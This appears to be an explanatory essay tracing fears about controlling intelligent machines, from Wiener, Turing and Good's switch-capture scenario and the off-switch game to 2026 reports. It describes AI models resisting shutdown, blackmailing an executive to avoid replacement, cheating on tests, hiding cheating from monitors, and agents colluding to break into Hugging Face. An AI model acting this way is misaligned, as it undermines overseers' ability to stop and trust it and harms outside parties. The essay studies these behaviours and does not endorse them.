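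Wiener wanted to keep a human expert involved where there is no exact rule for success. For machine translation, he suggested testing two independent machines by having one translate an English text into Danish and the other translate it back. If the result doesn't match the original, something has gone wrong, but he called this test necessary rather than sufficient. If one machine turns "horse" into the Danish word for "cow" and the other turns that word back into "horse", the English will match even though the Danish is wrong. Wiener's solution was for an expert translator to teach the machine and judge its work, preferably by choosing among several versions of each sentence rather than correcting a finished text. He wanted doctors to use diagnostic machines in the same way.

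An expert who judges every sentence limits how fast the machine can work, which brings back the problem of speed. Wiener accepted this limit and hoped only that, with the machine, the translator would get through considerably more text than he could alone.

He also gave a reason why people might not want to check a machine even when they had time. He described "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they never talk back. He thought some of them also wanted to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision, and compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. An official who wants to be able to blame the machine has a motive not to look too closely at what it is about to do.

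### Samuel's reply

Science published Samuel's refutation of Wiener's article on 16 September 1960, four months after the article appeared. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

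The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that hasn't been put in is almost exactly the belief Wiener had begun by rejecting. Samuel was in a good position to defend it, because he had written the program Wiener relied on and knew there was no magic in it. But a programmer's instructions can lead to an outcome he neither foresaw nor wanted.

Even a very short set of instructions can produce results that the programmer did not expect or want. Suppose a program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it takes 10 steps and never goes above 40. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The instructions have no will, and every step follows from them, but few people who had tried 26 would expect what happens with 27. A programmer who had left room for only three digits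 would not want it either, because 9,232 would not fit.

The danger Wiener described can also arise through what Samuel called subsidiary intentions. In the war game, the programmer intends to win on points, and the machine follows his rules to derive a plan that sacrifices 30 cities. Samuel could correctly say that the plan came from the programmer's intention, but the programmer would never have approved it.

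A machine without a will may still be hard to stop. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill can't stop it once it is rolling, even though where it lands depends entirely on the push and the slope.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) calls the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on a more optimistic paper that Wiener wrote in 1952, contrasts it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and says that his fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, and no machine had sacrificed a country to win a war game. That counts against anyone who expected a disaster soon. But Wiener's argument concerns learning machines that act quickly and irrevocably, before anyone can check them, and computers' good record in other kinds of work is only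 weak evidence about such machines.

In the same comments, Samuel approvingly quotes Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than of an independent will. The two men agreed, at least at that point, that the fault lay with people. Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is a fair objection to blaming the computer, but the owner of the bottle factory would still go bankrupt even if the mistake was his own.

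Samuel's reply works better against another of Wiener's arguments. Wiener says in the 1960 article that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants his slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that Greek philosophers often dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. He says the rule of machines that Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more capable.

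Wiener's example of the Greek slave shows that intelligence and obedience can conflict in people, but not that they must always conflict. The slave had wishes of his own before any Roman bought him. If a machine has no wishes of its own, as Samuel maintained, it has no reason to use its intelligence against its owner. An extremely intelligent machine could, in principle, have obedience as its only goal.

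But the slave can also dominate his master by advising him. Suppose the Roman asks his slave which ship to invest in. He is free to reject the answer, but he doesn't know enough to tell when he should. If the slave's advice has usually been good, the Roman will soon follow all of it, including the bad advice. This requires only that the slave knows more than his master, so it could happen with a machine that has no desires.

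## Could people simply switch a superior machine off?

People could switch off a superior machine only if somebody who could reach the switch still wanted to press it, and a machine cleverer than its operators might prevent that. In 1951, Alan Turing mentioned cutting the power but didn't claim that it would work. In 1970, I. J. Good explained how a machine could get round the switch by influencing who stood next to it. More recently, researchers have used a simple game to work out when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

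### Turing in 1951

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described a machine that would learn from experience, with "pleasure" signals to reinforce its habits and "pain" signals to disrupt them. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that once machines could think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would never die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

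Turing states this conclusion firmly, but he gives no date and doesn't explain how the machines would do it. His argument needs another step to get from intelligence to power, because being cleverer than someone isn't enough to control them. A caretaker can lock a mathematician out of her office, for example, however brilliant she is.

The remark about the power supply comes from *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May. Turing spends most of it defending the view that a suitably programmed computer could deserve to be called a brain. Near the end, he turns to people who oppose the idea simply because they dislike it. He says that a thinking machine might think better than we do, and that even if we could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He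 grants only for the sake of argument that cutting the power would work.

The talk is also more cautious about whether any of this will happen. Turing compares the danger to that of being superseded by pigs or rats, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He calls the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote", because if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

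Another part of *Can Digital Computers Think?* shows why "strategic moments" may be hard to choose. Turing accepts that a machine can do only what people order it to do, as Arthur Samuel later insisted against Wiener. But Turing adds that people need not know what their orders will lead to, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. Wiener later pointed out that an operator may then have a working switch and not know when to use it.

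### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given at IBM in December 1958, Good (1959) described how machines might far surpass people. Once people had a good enough machine, he said, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all scientific and technological problems, and nobody would need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

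Good explained his reasoning more precisely in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so it could design better machines than they can, and those could design better ones still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument gives good reason to expect a better machine, unless the existing one is near some limit, but it doesn't show how quickly the improvements would come. Suppose each machine is twice as good at design as the one before, and the first takes a year to design its successor. If every successor is equally hard to design, the designs take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole endless series fits into two years. If each successor is twice as hard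 to design as the last, every design takes a year. If each is three times as hard, the designs take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on, and progress slows down. Good's conclusion holds only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the machines' ability, and he gave no evidence that it would.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but admitted that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful". He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more.

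The speed of the transition determines how long people have to test their switch. According to lukeprog, John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that machines below a critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. Good also expected a critical size, and thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to that size. He therefore expected very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

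### Docile enough to tell us

In his best-known sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage in which he calls it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction. Gizmodo notes that people who quote him often leave out the condition. organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence just before it.

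With the proviso, Good is saying that people will need the machine's help to control it. This looks circular, because a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already behaving well, and people can't rely on advice from one that isn't. The advice might still be useful, though, because a docile machine could explain how to control its successors, or how to keep it docile if someone tampered with it.

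People might also be able to check an answer they couldn't have found. Someone who can't work out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 can easily confirm that 83 and 97 do. A method of control may be harder to check, though, because the only full test is to use it on a machine that might be trying to escape.

The machines would also have to stay docile from one design to the next. Suppose that each docile machine has a 95 per cent chance of producing a docile successor, and that a machine that isn't docile never produces one that is. The latest machine would have about a 60 per cent chance of being docile after ten designs, and about a 36 per cent chance after twenty. In a fast intelligence explosion, the machines might produce twenty designs before people had finished checking one.

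### Good's dates

Good offered his dates as guesses. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by 1½, if anyone did so in the next hundred years. The resulting range is about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that would transform science and advise governments. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he expected one within a few decades.

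The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good had based his estimates partly on the number of neurons in the brain and their speed compared with electronic parts, though in 1959 he called the number of neurons an argument against his date. The missed dates are evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't refute his argument about what such a machine could do, because no step in it depends on the year.

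He recommended preparing even if the chance of an early arrival was small, because the effects would be so large. In the 1970 article, he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed his association for that purpose.

### Who stands next to the switch?

In the same article, Good took up the suggestion that people should be ready to cut off an ultraintelligent machine's power. lukeprog quotes his reply, which describes how the machine could gradually make this impossible:

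1. It recommends the people who will operate it.
2. It recommends paying them well, and chooses older men who won't worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces them with robots, so that nobody switches it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who broke machines in the nineteenth century, and if necessary has them imprisoned or executed.

Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as they watch that of politicians. The machine in his account gains power by giving advice that people follow, and this changes who can reach its switch without the machine ever touching it. His account therefore explains how intelligence leads to power, a step that Turing left out. Elijah's golem became hard to stop for a physical reason, because it grew until its maker could hardly reach the word that stopped it.

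The details are speculation, since Good says only what the machine "could" do. A government could block this particular plan by refusing to let the machine advise on its own staff. But the basic weakness would remain, because a switch works only if someone knows that something is wrong and is willing to act, and a clever machine may be able to influence both.

Adding more operators helps less than it seems to. If five people each have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the machine when they should, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But if the machine has recommended all five because they trust it, they will tend to fail together, and the chance could be nearly as high as the 1 in 10 for one person.

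In his earlier 1962 essay, Good was more relaxed about taking a machine's advice. He looked forward to machines that made political and economic suggestions, and thought people would accept sensible suggestions if they came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". People who obey a machine because it looks impressive will probably also let it choose its operators.

He also wanted to end up with only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit and decide to merge into one. If either government then cut the power in its own country, the other half would keep running.

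A government might also be unwilling to cut the power. A writer named Cade, whom lukeprog also quotes, argued in 1966 that restricting what a machine knew would make its political advice worse, while removing the restrictions would virtually hand the country over to it. He thought that any major nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, which would have to copy it or submit to it. A government that switched off its own machine would give its rivals an advantage. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and anyone who believed that would hesitate to turn it off.

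### The off-switch game

Good's machine already has a reason to avoid being switched off, but he doesn't explain where the reason comes from. It can come from the machine's task, which the machine can't finish if it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." This reason doesn't depend on a will to live, which Samuel would have said a machine lacks.

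Russell and three colleagues then looked for a machine that would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a machine with a plan whose value to a particular person is *U*. The machine aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know *U*. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing her, which is worth *U*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
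- propose the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it, for *U*, or switch the machine off, for 0.

The person knows whether the plan is good for her, though she couldn't have written down all her preferences in advance. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| Choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
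| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The machine does best by waiting, so it keeps the off switch. Waiting scores 6 more than acting at once, and that difference is the expected harm (0.3 × 20) that the operator prevents.

The general result follows from the same reasoning. A machine that waits for the person to decide avoids the expected harm of acting on a bad plan and keeps the expected benefit of a good plan, which it would lose by switching itself off. Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off if the person always chooses rightly. Waiting is strictly better if the plan could be either good or bad, even when the machine is almost sure that it is good.

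This depends on her decision giving the machine information about *U*. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the machine off, waiting would be worth half of 1, or 0.5, so the machine would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison with lightning. They also describe a 2015 attempt by Nate Soares and others to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

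### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the switch when they shouldn't. Suppose a person always stops a bad plan but also stops one good plan in ten. The machine's choice then depends on how sure it is that its plan is good.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.1 |
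| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A machine that is certain its plan is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and only 9 by waiting, so it has a reason to disable the switch. It still has a reason to do so if the chance that the plan is good is above about 95 per cent. If the operator wrongly stopped half of all good plans, that threshold would fall to 80 per cent. This makes a superior machine harder to control, because the further it surpasses people, the more of its good plans they are likely to misjudge.

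Sometimes the machine would be right to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They also work out the case where the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is then

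*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*.

Here *S* measures how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow a plan as its value rises, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the machine's gain from her decisions depending on the plan's value, and the second is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random. More uncertainty increases the gain, but if her decisions don't depend on the value, *S* is 0 and there is no gain.

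The calculation assumes a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both assumptions as typically unrealistic. It shows that, for any belief and any pattern of error, the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

### A machine that stops being uncertain

The main objection to this approach is that the machine's uncertainty doesn't last. A machine that watches people, reads what they write and sees which plans they stop will learn what they want. Eventually it will be sure enough to act without them and will have no reason to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites two earlier discussions, one under the name "Problem of fully updated deference".

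Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In their game, the machine can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out whether the plan was good and then decide for itself. In the example with a 0.7 chance of success, waiting for the person who makes mistakes is worth 6.3. If the machine could learn the truth another way, it would get 7 minus any loss from finding out. It would therefore disable the switch whenever that loss was less than 0.7, even though it started out very uncertain.

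If the machine is right about what the person wants and does it, nothing has gone wrong. She gets 10 instead of 9, and the switch was only in the way. But people want an off switch mainly in case the machine's makers have made a mistake, and that mistake may be in how the machine learns what people want. Such a machine could become certain of something false, and it would then treat an attempt to stop it as another human error.

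Suppose a machine is always certain that its plan is worth +10, but one plan in ten is actually worth −20. It calculates that acting is worth 10 and that waiting for a person who can switch it off is worth only 9, because she sometimes presses the switch by mistake. It therefore acts. Its plans are actually worth 7 on average, and waiting would have been worth 8.1, so the person would have been better off with the switch despite her mistakes.

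Designers could try to prevent this by making the machine permanently unsure. But the machine would be less useful, because an underconfident machine keeps asking about plans it could safely carry out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from, which would presumably be large for a superior machine.

The game also assumes that the machine aims to serve people, which Good had called the important thing in 1959. If it aims only to grind as much flour as possible, the miller's opinion of the plan gives it no useful information, and waiting for him can only reduce its output. When advising on staff, a machine with other aims would recommend people who never pressed the switch, whereas one that served its operators would recommend people with good judgement, though both could describe their candidates as experienced and reliable.

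## Do present AI systems show the faults that earlier writers feared?

Present AI systems clearly show one of the five faults, literal obedience, though in a form that the writers of the old stories did not foresee. In tests, some systems also keep working after being told to stop. It is harder to say whether they have goals of their own. Dependence is still mostly a forecast, and unstable correction has only loose counterparts in present systems. In July 2026, several of these faults appeared together when AI agents left the test they were supposed to be taking and broke into another company's computers.

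Most of these systems are language models. Developers first train them to predict text on a vast amount of human writing, then train them further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. A model with tools such as a browser or the means to run programs can work for hours with nobody guiding each step, which makes it an artificial agent like the miller's mill.

### Working for the score

Developers can't read everything a model produces during training, so they often score it automatically. If the task is to write a program, the program is run on some tests, and training strengthens whatever the model did to pass them. Instead of writing a good program, a model can pass by finding out what the tests check and supplying only that, which researchers call reward hacking.

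In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit group that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so much that METR could not say how capable it was. A time horizon of ten hours means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours. It doesn't mean that the model can run for ten hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

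METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Some made-up figures show how one model can get such different results. Suppose it cheats more often on longer tasks, as in the second and third columns.

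| Length of task | Honest success | Cheating | Success rate if cheats fail | If cheats are left out | If cheats succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 5% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 10% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 45% | 20% | 45% | 56% | 65% |
| 64 hours | 25% | 35% | 25% | 38% | 60% |
| 256 hours | 10% | 45% | 10% | 18% | 55% |

The success rate drops below half between 4 and 16 hours under the first rule, and between 16 and 64 hours under the second. Under the third, it never drops below half, so the estimate is longer than any task in the test. METR did not consider any of its three real figures robust. Judging by other test scores, it thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes 270 hours hard to believe.

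Lucian's water-carrying pestle had the same basic problem, since what it maximised matched what Eucrates wanted only up to a point. But the pestle did what Eucrates told it to do, whereas a model that uses a forbidden strategy breaks its instructions to raise its score. In effect, its makers have instructed it both in words and through training, and the training can override the words. Better wording may therefore help less than it would have helped Eucrates, although METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

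### Asking a model to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues ran the most thorough early test of whether models accept being shut down, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

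OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent once the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The researchers also tried moving the instruction into the system prompt, the standing orders that a developer gives a model before any user speaks to it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, reports that this made most models more likely to resist, although one might expect it to give the instruction more weight.

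Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* blames unclear orders. The models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had told them which came first. The DeepMind team built a similar test for its own company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The model complied at once

- in 7 per cent of runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown;
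- in 84 per cent when they warned it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply;
- in 100 per cent when they added that shutdown came before everything else and explained how to comply;
- in 100 per cent when they also told it that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped.

The 7 per cent overstates the problem, because the team counted a model as failing if it did anything before complying, such as trying to save its results. The last version is the most informative, because a model acting to preserve itself should have resisted being wiped most of all, and this one never resisted it. The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers.

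In the comments under the post, one reader argued that the team had missed the main point. The reader said that a model that stays on to finish its sums has already worked out that staying on is useful, as Russell's robot does when it sees that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The same reasoning, on this view, would support many other actions that people don't want, and nobody can list them all in the instructions. Another commenter replied that a model could produce these results just by trying to finish its task, without any general drive to survive.

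The two commenters mostly agree about what the model did, but they disagree about whether the habit will spread as models take on longer tasks. 1,000 runs of one test can't show which of them is right. Even for this test, 100 per cent compliance leaves some doubt, because a model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would still complete 1,000 runs without failing about 37 per cent of the time.

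Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. Nothing in the test would have caused serious harm, the evidence comes from one study of one task, and once the instructions were clear, nearly all the resistance came from Grok 4.

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues dealt with some of these objections in a larger experiment, reported in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted requests to stop into records of programming work, some from standard tests and some from real developers' sessions. They ran 63,000 trials, using six kinds of request and seven models. They also gave the models a way to check whether a request carried the operator's signature. Overall, models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests, depending on the set of tasks.

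Before adding the signature, the researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment without it. They also hid requests to stop in the files the models were reading, where an outsider might plant one. The results for one set of tasks show the difficulty.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
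| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests to stop are unsigned, Gemini usually obeys its operator, but a stranger can stop it too. Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never stops for a stranger, but it also ignores nearly a quarter of its operator's requests to stop. The makers of the golem didn't face this trade-off, because a stranger would have had to get close enough to touch its forehead to stop it.

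Signing the request makes nearly every model more likely to stop, but some carried on even after checking the signature. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common stated reason there was that the task came first. In one test, Kimi accepted that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another, a message ordered Kimi to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, and it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out".

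Models that fail to stop usually keep working without saying so. In the runs without signatures, this accounted for 77 per cent of the failures, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of them. The rates also depend on what counts as resistance. Biyani's team looked at whether the model stopped. The scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) also counts a model as resisting if it pleads to keep running or asks for a backup copy, even politely.

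None of this yet shows a system that its operator cannot stop. An operator can normally end a program without asking the model inside it, much as Underhill could have taken a hammer to his old android. *The Law of Stop* argues that whether anyone can halt a system depends on what the model produces, what its software allows it to do, and who controls those permissions. The experiments measure only the first. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop. Good's machine, which chose the people who stood next to its switch, would also have passed these tests.

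### Blackmail in a staged office

The best-known evidence that models might act against the people in charge of them comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which gave sixteen models from several companies control of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

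A model that blackmails someone doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers had told the model to pursue a goal that the firm was about to abandon, so it may have blackmailed the executive to do its job. In another version, the replacement model would pursue the same goal. Some models still blackmailed the executive, which is harder to explain as an attempt to achieve the goal, though they may have been continuing a story the way such stories usually go.

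One objection is that the scenario is contrived. The emails contain little except the shutdown and the affair, and the model has few other ways to save itself, so the setup comes close to prompting the blackmail. Lynch and colleagues accept much of this, and in 2025 they knew of no such behaviour in real use. *The Law of Stop* makes the same complaint about the whole field, arguing that the dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect a test, and nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

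Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This weakens the suggestion that the models were only playing along, since suspecting a test might be expected to make a model more willing to misbehave, as no real person would suffer. The result isn't decisive, because the researchers did not control which runs made the model suspicious, and the runs that looked real to it may have differed in other ways.

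The rates of 80 and 96 per cent are therefore poor estimates of how often an AI office assistant will blackmail somebody, but they show that in 2025 the training of several leading models had not ruled it out.

### Needing the machine

Butler and Forster feared that people would come to need machines too much to stop them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed recent version of this fear. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. A government that gets £80 of every £100 of its revenue from taxes on wages has to keep its workers fairly healthy, educated and content. If AI does most of the work and the companies that own it pay the £80 instead, the government loses this reason to look after workers and gains a reason to please the companies.

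This can happen without anyone planning it or any machine seeking power. Each firm or ministry replaces people because the machine is cheaper or better, as the cloth-makers did when they gave up their hand looms. Kulveit and colleagues also think the effects would reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their money to influence governments, and governments that no longer need the public's cooperation could ignore its objections. People might keep the vote but find that it had less and less effect.

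The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a machine's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They think people will stay in charge and that supervising AI will make up more and more of their work.

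Slow change gives people more chances to notice what they are losing, but it doesn't by itself answer the worry about gradual disempowerment, because the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is slow by definition. The important disagreement is about supervision. If people properly check what the machines do, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right. If checking is so expensive that firms that do it properly lose out to firms that don't, the machines may make the decisions while people supervise in name only. Neither side can yet point to a country where its prediction has come true.

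### Corrections that go wrong

Training is a kind of feedback, because developers measure what a model does and adjust it. In principle, each correction could make the error larger, as happened with Jenkin's governor. No well-documented case closely matches this, but two recent findings come near it.

METR warns that if later models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Suppose that a model cheats on 20 tasks in 100 and a monitor catches 15 of the cases. The developers train the model against those 15. It becomes honest in 9 of them and learns to cheat in a way that the monitor misses in the other 6. Detected cheating falls from 15 cases to none, while undetected cheating rises from 5 to 11.

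The correction has reduced the total from 20 to 11, so the process isn't unstable. But the developers now measure no error and have no reason to continue correcting, whereas anyone could see Jenkin's shaft jerking. For this reason, METR took some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training might teach the model to hide its intentions there.

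The second finding is from OpenAI, where agents in one training run increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of them finished their tasks that way and received a reward for it, which could strengthen the habit. This is feedback that makes a fault grow, as it did for the miller, but he corrected too far in the right direction, while the scoring here pushed in the wrong one. It acted like a governor connected backwards, which opens the steam valve when the engine is already running too fast.

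### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR and Redwood Research, describes the incident.

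The agents were not hostile to Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, because ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets have no usable weakness of the right kind. Within hours the agents had found another way to produce the right answers. But they believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got improperly. So they set out to learn how the scoring worked, and thought that Hugging Face might hold some clues.

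Hundreds of the agents attacked a company to get around a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI had included. They could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

Redwood Research reports a search of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven wanted the scoring program or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their fellow agents. These figures are rough because an AI system sorted the reasoning and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. The agents' written reasons may also differ from their real ones. However, the written reasons agree with what Hugging Face found, according to Fortune (2026). An employee who helped write Hugging Face's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

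This looks mostly like the fault that METR found in June. The agents had instructions to use one specified weakness, but they worked for the score instead. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found one that called it malicious and decided not to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

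The agents' help for one another is harder to classify. Some knowingly gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest, and one called this "altruistic". No operator had asked for this, so it is perhaps the best evidence in the affair that the agents had goals of their own. But a researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working together in some cases, so they may have been carrying a trained habit into the wrong situation rather than choosing a new goal.

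The agents harmed both outsiders and their operator. According to Axios, they ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and an account at a third service. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data. Agents later attacked the computers around their own test, gained administrators' rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and could read 956 stored secrets. Nobody was physically hurt. Hugging Face was much like the carter in the miller's yard, who gets hurt because he is near the machine.

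OpenAI also had a way to stop its agents and did not use it. On 27 June an alarm drew attention to the agents' messages, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. This fits Wiener's point that an operator can have a working switch and not know when to use it. Early on 12 July, most of the attackers stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

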